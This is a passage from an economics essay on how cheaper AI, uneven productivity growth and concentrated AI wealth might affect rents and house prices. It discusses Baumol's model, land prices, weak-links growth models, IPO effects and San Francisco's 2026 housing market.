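| ρ = 2 (people tire quickly) | 3.58 → 13.18 | 3.58 → 1.32 | 6.42 → 8.68 |
| ρ = 1 | 6.67 → 66.67 | 6.67 → 6.67 | 3.33 → 3.33 |
| ρ = 0.5 (people tire slowly) | 8.54 → 95.12 | 8.54 → 9.51 | 1.46 → 0.49 |

The rows start at different rents because they describe people with different tastes, so only the change within each row matters. In the first row, rent can rise by at most 56%, to 10, because households would have 10 units of everything else even if the automated good became free.

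Nobody in this example loses, because every household owns the space it lives in. A tenant household with the same 10 units of everything else but no space of its own does less well. With ρ = 2, it can rent 0.57 units of space when A is 1 and 0.52 when A is 10, a loss of about 8%. But it also gets 3.5 times as much of the automated good and about a quarter more of everything else, which leaves it better off by its own preferences.

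### What the formula means for a household budget

The nurse from the earlier example spends $2,000 a month on rent, $200 on digital services and $2,800 on everything else. Suppose all households have the same budget, nobody can add homes, and people split any savings between rent and everything else in the same proportion as now. If digital services became free and people wanted no more of them, the formula gives a new rent of (2,000/2,800) × 3,000, or about $2,143. The nurse would save $200 and pay $143 more in rent. Free digital services could raise rents by about 7% at most through this channel, because they are such a small part of the budget.

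Cheap physical goods could raise rents much more than cheap software. Suppose robots also made half of the nurse's $2,800 of other purchases nearly free, and people wanted no more of those goods than before. The rent would then be (2,000/1,400) × 3,000, or about $4,286. The nurse would save $1,600 in all but face a rent increase of $2,286. A nurse who owns no property and gets no raise would have to move to a home about two thirds the size of the old one. In this model, the fall in manufacturing and food costs that the optimists hope for would hurt tenants more than cheap software, unless people responded by buying a lot more of those goods.

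### Weaknesses of the model

The most important simplification is that total resources, M, never grow, although AI should make the economy larger. If M doubles and people keep spending the same share of it on AI, both AI spending and rents double. Rents therefore depend on total resources as well as on the share spent on the automated good. So rising rents in a city where AI spending is also rising, such as San Francisco, are no evidence against Song's argument.

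The model also leaves out new construction. In the ρ = 2 case, rent rises by 35%. If builders added 1% more space for every 1% rise in rent, rent would rise by only about 16%, ignoring the resources used in construction. Song acknowledges this gap, and also that the model might no longer produce a single price if it included several scarce goods that people want together.

Song assumes that AI companies sell at cost, so all the money people spend on AI pays for workers, power and materials that the rest of the economy can no longer use. If a company instead charges well above cost, the difference goes to its shareholders and staff, who can spend it on homes. High spending on AI would then do much less to hold rents down.

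The paper has no data on actual rents or spending. Song chose the simulation numbers to check the theorems, not to make forecasts. Song used AI tools extensively, including for the algebra, simulation code and drafting, and had yet to complete a final check of the proofs by hand. But the central equation takes only a few lines to derive and holds under Song's assumptions. The open question is whether real households behave as if ρ were above or below 1.

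### Spending on AI as its price falls

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The measured fall varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only about threefold a year on a harder set.

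Customers mostly did not keep these savings. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell 1,000-fold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed about the same during 2025 because they moved to better models. Customers also used far more tokens, so their bills grew. The paper cites an estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies' spending on direct access to AI models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year.

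In June, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. The consultancy Bain found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while use grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level, which makes the total bill 2.75 times as large.

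This looks like ρ below 1, but models also improved and more companies adopted them, and both would have raised spending even at constant prices. To separate out the effect of price, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell the same open-source model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. A seller with a 1% lower price got 1.08% to 1.11% more use. In Song's model, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.9, which means spending rises slightly as prices fall.

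But some of those customers only switched sellers, so the whole market must respond less than that. Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts probably do not raise total spending in the short run, but leave open whether the cuts do so over several years, because companies need time to find new uses. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that total demand responds weakly to price, except for some very cheap models that people began using for many more tasks.

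In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discounted two of its three GPT-5.6 models, creating something close to an experiment. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, between 27 July and 14 August daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna, the cheapest model, and 5.6-fold for Terra, the mid-range one, while use of the undiscounted top model barely changed. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) put the cut in Luna's list price at roughly 80%. If OpenRouter customers paid a fifth of the old price, they spent about 2.8 times as much on Luna. But most of OpenAI's gain in share came from other companies' models, so total spending on AI rose by much less.

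AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, are also using more tokens. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while quality-adjusted prices fell. Its estimates of how much of the increase was due to price differed even in direction. People give harder jobs to better models, so it is difficult to separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of harder jobs.

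Some AI prices are rising, too. Summerville (2026) found in *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* that customers who moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which had twice the list price, paid 49% to 92% more. Their costs less than doubled because the new model wrote shorter answers to long prompts. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows AI prices, noted that Google planned to double the prices of two Gemini 4 models on 1 December, while small models from Anthropic and OpenAI cost only $0.10 per million input tokens.

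Song's model depends on total spending on digital work, which none of these figures fully covers. Token sales can rise while that total falls. If a company replaces $10,000 of human translation with $500 of AI, its spending on AI rises by $500 but its total spending on translation falls by $9,500.

The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that many companies were adding AI costs without cutting their payrolls by as much. Rogelberg reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months, then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. A vice president at Nvidia said his team's computing cost far more than its employees. In June, the economist Alex Imas said that data on the whole US economy showed almost no job losses from AI and that demand for senior software engineers had, if anything, grown. Total spending on digital work had probably not fallen by mid-2026, so this channel was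 not yet pushing rents up. That could change quickly if companies began to replace staff on a large scale.

### What stays scarce

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, expects people to spend much of the money they save on the services of teachers, nurses, therapists and others whose presence is part of what customers pay for. Imas calls this the "relational sector". The main precedent is food. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, compared with less than 2% today. Americans eat more than they did then, but they spend a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on services. In Song's terms, ρ for food was above 1.

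Imas relies on research by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimate that rising incomes explain more than 75% of such shifts between sectors and that changes in relative prices explain the rest. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. These findings cast doubt on Song's assumption that people always split their spending between space and everything else in the same ratio. Rents will rise by less than the formula predicts if richer people want human services above all, and by more if they care more about location, as Turner argued.

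Imas also finds that people value a thing more when others can't have it. In one experiment, participants offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group would not be able to buy it. In another, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made art print by 44%, but that of an AI-made print by only 21%. This desire is hard to satisfy by producing more goods, because it depends on other people going without. It could also apply to homes on a sought-after street, although Imas did not test that.

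Six months before Song, Trammell reached the same threshold in the Forethought essay on human labour. If the value of one more machine-made good falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles, spending shifts towards whatever remains scarce. Trammell thinks this probably won't happen, because people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago might have expected people to get all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and then spend the rest of their money on singers. But people invented cars and phones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today, because rivals kept introducing new drinks.

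If Trammell is right, ρ for machine-made goods as a whole will stay at or below 1 for a very long time. In Song's model, rents would then take a constant or shrinking share of the economy's resources. The model has a single automated good that never changes, so it cannot directly show the effect of new products.

Trammell expects some things to stay scarce, including natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. People may also keep spending on contests such as lawsuits, advertising and wars, where each side gains by outspending the other. Money spent on these contests is not used to bid for flats, at least until the lawyers and advertisers spend their fees.

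Computing power may have become scarce too. In a June 2026 interview with Imas and Trammell, Dwarkesh Patel cited research by the economist Chad Jones showing that spending on computing had been a falling share of the economy, even though the number of transistors in the world had grown at least a trillionfold. Trammell described this as a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of a given amount of computation halves every 18 months. But Patel said that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better models had made each chip more useful. In Song's simulations, the income from a fixed stock of chips falls from 64 to almost nothing if better technology lets the same chips satisfy a fixed demand, but rises from 446 to 607 if there is a hard limit on output and people still want more.

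Nobody has measured ρ for everything that AI and robots might make. Imas told Patel that economists lack data on how consumers respond to prices and called for a "Manhattan Project for data". People cannot report how much they would buy of goods that do not exist yet, so even a very large survey could not fully test Trammell's argument.

In the same conversation, Patel agreed with Trammell that being near other people will matter less in an automated economy, but made an exception for the human services that Imas describes. If Imas is right, that exception could be large. Nurses, teachers and baristas have to live within reach of the people they serve, so some of what customers pay for their services will go to their landlords.

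## Uneven productivity growth and the Baumol effect

Work that takes up a person's time tends to become more expensive as the rest of the economy gets more productive. William Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, explained why with a model of two sectors, one with fast productivity growth and one with slow. In the fast sector, labour is only a means to make the product. People buying air conditioners don't care how many hours went into them, so factories can keep cutting the hours. In the slow sector, customers pay for the labour itself. A half-hour quintet takes two and a half hours of labour from five musicians, and playing it faster would spoil it. Baumol's other examples of slow work included teaching, hospital care, and building and running large stately houses.

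### A house priced in software

Suppose a programmer produces one unit of software an hour and a house takes 2,000 hours to build. If we ignore land and materials for now, as Baumol did, the house costs as much as 2,000 units of software. If programmers then become ten times as productive while builders' productivity stays the same, the house costs as much as 20,000 units of software, though it still takes 2,000 hours to build.

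Baumol assumed that wages in the two sectors rise and fall together, because builders would leave for software jobs if their own pay fell too far behind. If everyone earns W an hour, then

cost of a house ÷ cost of a unit of software = 2,000W ÷ (W/10) = 20,000

and the wage cancels out. If W rises from $30 to $300, software still costs $30 and the house goes from $60,000 to $600,000. If W stays at $30, software falls to $3 and the house stays at $60,000. The relative price changes by the same amount either way, so the Baumol effect does not depend on inflation.

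Nobody in this example is worse off. An hour's pay buys ten times as much software as before, and the house still costs the same number of hours of work. The nurse from the earlier example would gain too. Nurses can look after only about as many patients as before, but their pay rises along with programmers' pay because a hospital that pays too little will lose staff to other employers.

The slow sector can take a much larger share of income without making anyone poorer. Suppose 50 of 100 workers build houses and 50 write software. If people always want houses and software in the same proportion, then after the tenfold improvement in software productivity, about 91 workers will build houses and nine will write software. Housing's share of income rises from 50% to 91%, yet everyone gets 82% more of both goods. Economic growth slows from half the rate of software productivity growth to an eleventh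 of it, because few people still work in the sector that is improving.

If people instead keep dividing their spending equally between housing and software, 50 workers still build the same number of houses and everyone gets ten times as much software. The share of income people spend on slow work therefore depends on how readily they accept more software in place of more housing, much like ρ in Song's model.

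### When wages do not follow

Baumol allowed one exception, which he considered most unlikely: costs in the slow sector would not rise if its labour market were somehow "sealed off" and its wages held constant. AI could hold down wages there in a similar way. If it does the programming, builders and nurses can no longer threaten to leave for software jobs, and former programmers may look for work on building sites and in hospitals.

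The wage then no longer cancels out, because the cost of software depends on computing while the cost of a building still depends on wages. If builders' wages fall, the building gets cheaper, but the site can get more expensive at the same time if the owners of AI companies bid for it. The table adds a site to the earlier house. The lower wage and higher site price in its last row are assumptions.

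| | Hourly wage | Building | Site | Price of the house | Hours of work to buy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $30 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | 4,000 |
| Programmers become ten times as productive and all wages follow | $300 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | 4,000 |
| AI replaces programmers, wages fall and AI owners bid for sites | $20 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 | 6,000 |

In the second row, everyone has ten times as much money and spends the same share of it on sites, so site prices rise tenfold. The house also costs ten times as much, so it is just as affordable as before. In the last row, the price of the house has not changed, but buying it takes 50% more work, and all of the extra hours pay for the site.

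The last row assumes that the buyer's pay falls as much as the builder's. The building would be cheaper for a nurse whose pay held up while builders' pay fell. More people looking for building work could also mean more homes, where planning rules allow them. But low wages could bring back large stately homes, which Baumol thought had almost disappeared because they had become too expensive to run even for the wealthy. If wages fall while fortunes grow, the wealthy can afford to staff them again, and big houses use a lot of land.

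The link between wages in fast- and slow-growing sectors appears to have been weakening before the current AI boom. In a working paper on US data from 1948 to 2017, Munoz et al. found that slow-growing sectors had been absorbing surplus workers while real wages in the fast-growing sectors rose more slowly. The data end too early to show any effect of today's AI models. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* raises the related problem that poorer households may be unable to afford personal services if their prices rise while inequality grows.

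### Slow industries since 1948

Data on US industries from 1948 to 2001 fit Baumol's prediction about prices well. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, found that industries with slow technical progress clearly had rising relative prices, and that their output fell relative to that of other industries.

Construction is an extreme case. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) found in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* that construction productivity grew faster than the rest of the economy's in the 1950s and well into the 1960s, then started to fall. By 2020, the industry's value added per worker (revenue minus the cost of materials and other purchases, adjusted for price changes) was about 40% lower than in 1970. Manufacturing workers became more than nine times as productive between 1950 and 2020.

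The size of the fall depends on how economists adjust for prices. From 1970, the construction price index rose by 5.47% a year and the whole-economy index by 3.37%. Over 50 years, that difference makes construction about 2.7 times as expensive relative to prices in general. If the construction index overstates price rises, it understates productivity. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the whole-economy index instead, they found that construction productivity grew nearly as fast as productivity elsewhere.

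They therefore also counted houses. In the early 1990s, American firms completed 2.63 single-family homes a year for each employee, and in the five years to 2020 they completed 2.35. Because homes had become larger, the floor space completed per employee rose, but only by about 0.5% a year, compared with 2% a year for productivity in the whole economy. This count misses other improvements in quality, such as better insulation, but it suggests that productivity in home building really has grown slowly. Across 29 countries, construction productivity grew by an average of 0.4% a year between 1996 and 2019, compared with 1.6% for their economies as a whole.

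Builders' pay also behaved as Baumol assumed. Between 1950 and 2020 it kept up with pay across the whole economy, growing 0.14 percentage points a year faster, even though builders' productivity had stopped growing. To raise that productivity, the robots and faster permits that optimists hope for would have to reverse a trend that has lasted half a century.

### How much of the rise in house prices was land

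Builders' low productivity explains little of the rise in house prices. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) compiles yearly house prices for 14 advanced economies, going back as far as 1870, from more than 60 sources. Adjusted for inflation, prices barely changed between the late nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth, then rose by a factor of 3.3 between 1950 and 2012.

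To split this rise into land and buildings, Knoll and colleagues treated a house as a mixture of the two. If land accounts for half of a home's value, then

growth in house price = (growth in land price)^0.5 × (growth in building cost)^0.5

The equation gives the land price from data on house prices and building costs. Building costs rose by a factor of 1.5, so land prices must have risen by a factor of about 7.5. Land therefore accounts for 84% of the rise in house prices. That share is 76% if land makes up a quarter of a home's value and 92% if it makes up three quarters. By country, it ranges from 73% in Britain to 96% in Finland, and is 89% in the United States.

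Because the land price is calculated as what remains of the house price after building costs, any error in building costs affects it. The figures from Goolsbee and Syverson suggest that building costs may have risen by more than Knoll and colleagues assumed, although the two series are hard to compare because the American one covers all construction and leaves out materials. But even if building costs had doubled instead of rising by half, land would still account for about 71% of the increase in house prices. Knoll and colleagues also found actual land prices for a few countries, and in the four where they could make the comparison, these closely followed their calculated prices.

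The Baumol effect works through builders' wages, so it cannot explain most of the rise in house prices since 1950, which came from land. Land's share of the value of American housing rose from about 20% just before the First World War to 38% in 2010. The 2010 share was 54% in Britain and 77% in Japan.

These are purchase prices, so they overstate the burden on tenants to the extent that falling interest rates drove the rise. Land also did not always become more expensive as people got richer. Incomes grew a great deal between 1870 and 1950, yet real land prices stayed about level before the First World War and fell between the wars. They did not return to their pre-1913 level until the 1970s, and have roughly doubled since 1980. Japanese house prices fell in the two decades before 2012. Growing wealth can therefore push land prices up for decades, but it can also fail to do so for just as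 long.

### Weak links

Several economists have applied Baumol's idea to AI by looking at tasks instead of whole industries. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones considered an economy in which AI could take over research as well as production. Growth in such an economy could in principle become explosive, but according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they argue that the sectors that are hard to improve keep growth in check.

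Two opposing forces then determine how much of people's income goes to the tasks that machines cannot do. Better machines make the automated tasks cheaper, which leaves a larger share of income for the other tasks. But machines also keep taking over new tasks, which reduces that share. If the two forces balance, the share can stay steady for a long time, even while machines improve quickly.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. In their model, tasks are "weak links", which means that a shortage of one holds back everything else. A number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily people can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. They use σ = 0.3, which means not easily at all. With only two tasks, programming (P) and building (B), total output Y would be

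Y = (P^(−7/3) + B^(−7/3))^(−3/7)

Suppose programming and building start at the same level of output, and total income is 100, split equally between programmers and builders. If programming output rises tenfold and building output stays the same, total income rises to only 134. Builders receive more than 99% of it, and total pay for programming falls from 50 to less than 1. Even an unlimited amount of programming would raise total income to no more than 135.

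Weak links thus lead people to spend nearly all their income on what AI cannot make. Whether workers benefit depends on what the weak link is. In the example, builders' income rises from 50 to almost 134 because their labour is scarce. If robots could also do the building and only the sites were scarce, landowners would receive that income by the same arithmetic.

Patel mentioned to Imas and Trammell that the share of income paid for computing has fallen, which supports a low σ. In American business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. However, these statistics date from 2024, so they miss later spending on AI data centres. Other estimates of how easily machines can replace workers range from 0.3 to 0.7, well below 1.

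Jones and Tonetti also assume a fixed list of tasks, so new technology only provides better ways of doing old ones, such as tilling the soil with a tractor. If people keep inventing new goods, as Trammell argues, the share of income left for land and human work will grow more slowly.

Weak links have not yet brought growth to a halt because machines have also taken over a great deal of work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had been confined to the tasks they already did in 1950. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines took over, a measurement they call "heroic".

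If AI continues this pattern, they expect growth to reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the model, incomes become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the big gains will not arrive until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Critics expect that to happen sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey thinks in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts comes from how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

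Wages depend heavily on when machines take over human tasks. While human tasks remain weak links, they attract a growing share of income. Once machines take them over, that income goes to the owners of the machines. *Data-Driven Automation (2026)* models machines that improve at a task by collecting data from doing it. If people cannot easily substitute one task for another, machines in this model eventually take over every task, and capital's share of income approaches 100% because the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect.

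### Bottleneck work

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price will rise without limit. Possible examples are producing energy and feeding and sheltering people. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

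In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, because growth would otherwise depend on a fixed number of people. People may still do some supplementary work, but their wages don't keep up with the growth of the economy. If the computing needed to replace an hour of a waiter's work costs $40, no employer will pay the waiter more than $40 an hour, however rich the customers become.

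Restrepo therefore expects labour's share of income to shrink towards zero, because AI can do whatever is essential and the price of everything else has a ceiling. This is the opposite of the result from the weak-links model. If the economy has 99 times as much computing power as it would take to replace all human work, workers can receive at most 1% of total income.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that AI can do all essential work. Walking and handling objects are easy for people but hard for machines, while chess and difficult mathematics are the reverse, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) replaces the assumption with one in which machines cannot do at least one essential physical task at any cost. People then keep doing that task even when computing power grows without limit. If the task were plumbing, plumbers would be the bottleneck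 and could charge high wages, which would make homes expensive, much as Baumol's model predicts.

Restrepo also shares parrotrobot's view that total wages cannot fall below their pre-AI level, because workers could always set up a zone without AI. Restrepo acknowledges that the zone would need scarce resources such as land and energy, but expects AI to expand the supply of both. That is more plausible for energy than for land near a hospital.

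Restrepo adds that even if land stays scarce, wages and land rents combined would still rise, and finds this reassuring because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of society as a whole, but tenants own no land, and their wages can fall while the total rises. Suppose wages fall from 90 to 70 while the rents paid to landowners rise from 10 to 50. The total rises from 100 to 120, but tenants lose more than a fifth of their pay.

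## Whether it matters that the gains go to a few people

Whether Restrepo's point about total income is reassuring depends on who receives the income, as the example of the 100 households shows. Ten households received an extra 9,000 between them, and the rent rose from 30 to 57 per unit. If all 100 households shared the 9,000 equally instead, each would earn 190 and spend 30% of it, or 57, on housing. Total housing spending would again be 5,700 for 100 units, so the rent would still be 57. But every household would keep its whole unit and have 133 left for everything else, compared with 70 before.

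If everyone spends the same share of income on housing, rents depend on total income, and its distribution affects only who gets the space. Landlords collect an extra 2,700 whether the gains go to a few people or are shared equally. If they are shared equally, each tenant earns 90 more and pays 27 of it to the landlord.

The rents match only if we assume that the rich spend the same share on housing as everyone else and will accept any unit. The table shows rents when those assumptions change.

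| Who gets the extra 9,000, and how they spend it | Rent per unit | Space for each of the ninety | Money each of the ninety has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 households equally, spending 30% on housing | 57 | 1.00 | 133 |
| Ten households, spending 30% | 57 | 0.53 | 70 |
| Ten households, spending 10% of it | 39 | 0.77 | 70 |
| Ten households, spending 50% of it | 75 | 0.40 | 70 |
| Ten households, spending 30%, but only in a district with 20 units | 150 there, 34 elsewhere | 0.89 | 70 |

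In the third row, concentration keeps the rent down to 39, because the rich put little of their new money into housing. The ninety would still be better off with an equal share of the gains, even at a rent of 57.

### Inequality and average house prices

*Income Distribution and Housing Prices* (Määttänen and Terviö, 2013) tests something close to this comparison on real cities. In its model, homes differ in quality and can't be split. Each household lives in one home, with the richest household in the best one, the second richest in the second best, and so on. A home costs as much as the cheapest home plus all the price steps between the two. The size of each step depends on how much the households at that point in the ranking will pay to avoid the next-worse home.

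Suppose the cheapest home costs 100, the middle one 150 and the best one 250. If the rich get richer, the gap between the middle and best homes might grow from 100 to 200, so the best home would cost 350 and the other two the same as before. If poorer households also lose income, the gap between the cheapest and middle homes might shrink from 50 to 20. The middle home would then cost 120 and the best one 320. A loss of income near the bottom therefore lowers the price of every home above the cheapest, while a gain at the top raises only the prices at the top.

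Määttänen and Terviö applied the model to six American metropolitan areas, using survey data from 1998 and 2007. They compared prices under actual 2007 incomes with what prices would have been if everyone's income had grown at the area's average rate. The population and the housing stock were the same in both cases. Average prices would have been 0% to 10% higher with even growth. Uneven growth raised prices only in the top tenth of the market, by up to 12%.

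This is good evidence against the idea that concentration by itself makes ordinary homes more expensive. But prices are lower partly because poorer households have less money to bid with, so the lower prices don't make them better off. The model also has no newcomers, and households in it can't buy a second home or combine two flats. The survey doesn't report exact prices for the most expensive homes, so the results leave out the top 3% of the market, where much of the money from AI is likely to go first.

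### What the rich do with their savings

If the ten households spend only a tenth of their extra income on housing, they may save much of the rest. Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, traced where such savings went in the United States. Since the early 1980s, yearly saving by the top 1% has risen by 3% to 4% of national income. Investment did not rise with it, and the money instead financed borrowing by the government and the bottom 90% of households. About half of the financial assets the rich accumulated were ultimately claims on household and government debt.

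So a rich household can affect house prices without buying a house, because its savings can fund someone else's mortgage. In Mian and colleagues' companion model, rising inequality leads to more debt and lower interest rates. If extra saving lowers the interest rate from 5% to 4%, the price of the earlier home with a yearly rent of 10 rises from 250 to 333, although its rent stays the same.

A first-time buyer who borrows the whole price would pay about 13.3 a year in interest, only slightly more than the earlier 12.5. But a 20% deposit rises from 50 to 67, which is a serious obstacle for someone without savings. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* connects the same pattern to the long rise in share and home prices.

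This channel does not seem to be making American homes more expensive now. Carbonaro (2026), in *Map Shows Where Home Values Have Grown the Most and Least*, reports that the average 30-year mortgage rate rose from 6.26% to 7.28% in the year to 19 November 2026, and names the war with Iran as a large factor. AI companies are also absorbing savings to build data centres, whereas Mian and colleagues found that the earlier savings did not lead to more investment. If AI companies built less while AI wealth stayed concentrated, rates could fall and house prices could again rise faster than rents.

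### Crowding into a few places

In the last row of the table, the ten rich households want to live only in a district with 20 units. They spend 3,000 there, which raises the rent to 150. The other ninety spend 2,700 on the remaining 80 units, where the rent rises only from 30 to about 34. The average rent is still 57, but the ninety lose about a ninth of their space instead of nearly half. If the district had only ten units, rents elsewhere would not change, but any of the ninety who lived in the district would have to move out.

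Matlack and Vigdor (2008) also argue, in *Do rising tides lift all prices?*, that simple models predict income gains at the top will raise the prices poorer people pay, but that this need not happen if rich and poor buy different products. In real cities, the housing markets for rich and poor are only partly separate, because people who are outbid in one district look in the next.

The same can happen to a whole city as to a district. *Superstar Cities* (Gyourko, Mayer and Sinai, 2013) found that house prices had grown much faster in some American metropolitan areas than in others over 50 years. It attributes the differences to the limited room to build in some attractive places and the growing number of high-income families nationally. NBER's summary of the research, *Why Do House Prices Rise Faster in Some Cities?*, reports that the number of families in metropolitan areas doubled while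 the number earning more than $140,000 (in 2000 dollars) grew more than eightfold.

Suppose a country has 100 families, five of them rich, and one city with ten homes where every family would like to live. The rich families take five homes and families with ordinary incomes take the other five, so the price of the last home depends on what ordinary families can pay. Now suppose the country grows to 200 families, 40 of them rich, while the city stays the same, with ten homes. Rich families compete with one another for the last home, and its price jumps to what they can pay.

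Gyourko and colleagues found that poorer families are crowded out of superstar cities, where the share of high-income families is 43% higher than in average cities. They found the same pattern among towns within one metropolitan area. They did not test AI wealth, but their argument suggests that the number of newly rich people matters as well as the amount of money. If one family in the imaginary country had received all the gains, the last home would still have gone to an ordinary family at about the old price. Musk's trillion dollars may therefore raise the price of a typical home less than the shares of several thousand AI employees who want to live in the same few cities would.

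Buyers with more money also tend to pay more for the same house. For each extra dollar American movers made on their previous home, they paid about six cents more for the next one, after adjusting for its quality and local price trends. When incoming movers' gains were 10% larger, local house prices grew by about 0.4 percentage points more. This effect is small, but it adds to that of any increase in the number of buyers.

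### House prices near companies that go public

A stock-market listing suddenly increases local wealth, so economists have used listings to measure how such wealth affects house prices. In *Cash to Spend*, Hartman-Glaser, Thibodeau and Yoshida (2018) combined data on California companies' stock-market listings from 1993 to 2017 with records of home sales. They adjusted prices for differences between homes, then compared price changes within ten miles of each company's headquarters with changes in the surrounding area.

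The study looked separately at three dates. When a company files to go public, its shareholders learn that they will probably be able to sell. When trading starts, they learn what their shares are worth. When the lock-up ends, usually some months later, they can sell.

Companies may choose places where prices were already rising faster, so Hartman-Glaser and colleagues repeated the analysis with false dates. Prices near the headquarters had already been growing faster, by about 0.6% over the period they measured. After subtracting this trend, they found that prices rose by 1.0% after the filing and 0.8% after the listing, and hardly at all after the lock-up ended. On a $1 million home, the first two increases total about $18,000. In the one or two miles closest to the headquarters, the earlier trend was about as large as the apparent effect of the listing, so the study cannot show that the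 listing raised prices more there.

Employees with valuable shares apparently buy homes before they can sell the shares. Hartman-Glaser and colleagues think this happens because Californian banks are used to lending to people with this kind of wealth. In their earlier study of Denver, however, the largest effect came when the lock-up ended and employees could sell.

The published version, *Cash to spend* (Hartman-Glaser, Thibodeau and Yoshida, 2023), estimates the increase at 0.7% to 0.9% around filing and listing. In an analysis that treated San Francisco Bay as a barrier to commuting, prices stayed higher after filings but rose only temporarily after listings and lock-ups.

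These effects are small, and The Diff, a finance newsletter, describes the average effect of listings on house prices as hard to distinguish from zero. The newsletter suggests that hiring matters more. Facebook's early team rented a Bay Area house to work in soon after the company's launch, and Facebook now employs tens of thousands of people there. On this view, a few thousand new millionaires add less to demand than all those workers. According to Rice Business, however, researchers at three American universities found that listings tend to lift local employment, spending and real estate. They attribute this to the listing itself, not to the money the company raises. That fits Anthropic, because the listing lets its staff eventually sell their shares.

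Anthropic is far larger than the companies in these studies. Uber was worth about $82 billion when it listed in 2019, and San Francisco's chief economist, Ted Egan, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth more than ten times as much (Maxwell 2026, for the local news site SFist). Hartman-Glaser and colleagues found larger price effects when a listing raised more money, but we can't safely scale a 1% effect up to Anthropic's size. The timing of past price effects may be a better guide than their size. If the Californian pattern holds, much of the effect on house prices should have come before Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

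### San Francisco's housing market in 2026

San Francisco home prices did jump before the listing. In September, NPR reported that the city's median sale price had risen 25% in a year, according to the property broker Compass. In June, 44 homes sold for at least $1 million more than the asking price. Many buyers were AI executives in their thirties and early forties with young children. Compass found that the increases were concentrated in a few upscale neighbourhoods.

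The best-known independent index, the S&P Cotality Case-Shiller, shows a much smaller rise for the wider metropolitan area. It tracks repeat sales of the same single-family homes, and it put the San Francisco area's increase at 0.41% in the year to November 2025 (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026). In the year to September 2026, the three fastest-growing of the index's 20 areas were Chicago at 6.9%, New York at 5.8% and Miami at 4.6%, according to *Case-Shiller* (McBride, 2026). San Francisco's increase must therefore have been below 4.6%, which is less than 1% after consumer price inflation of 3.7%.

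Home prices fell in most areas between August and September. San Francisco was one of only three where they rose, though by much less than in the months before (Randall, 2026, *US home price growth stalls as regional divide deepens in fall*).

The Compass figure and the index can both be right because they measure different things. A median depends on which homes sell. Suppose five homes sell one year for $1.0 million, $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2.0 million and $4.0 million. The median is $1.5 million. The next year, a second $4.0 million home sells instead of the $1.0 million one. The median rises by a third to $2.0 million, although no home has changed in value. An index of repeat sales avoids this problem.

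The index also covers the suburbs, so if prices rose 25% in places with a sixth of the area's housing value and stayed flat everywhere else, it would rise by only about 4%. It also lags, because the September figure averages sales that closed in July, August and September, and buyers had agreed to some of those sales as early as May.

#### Rents and the rest of the Bay Area

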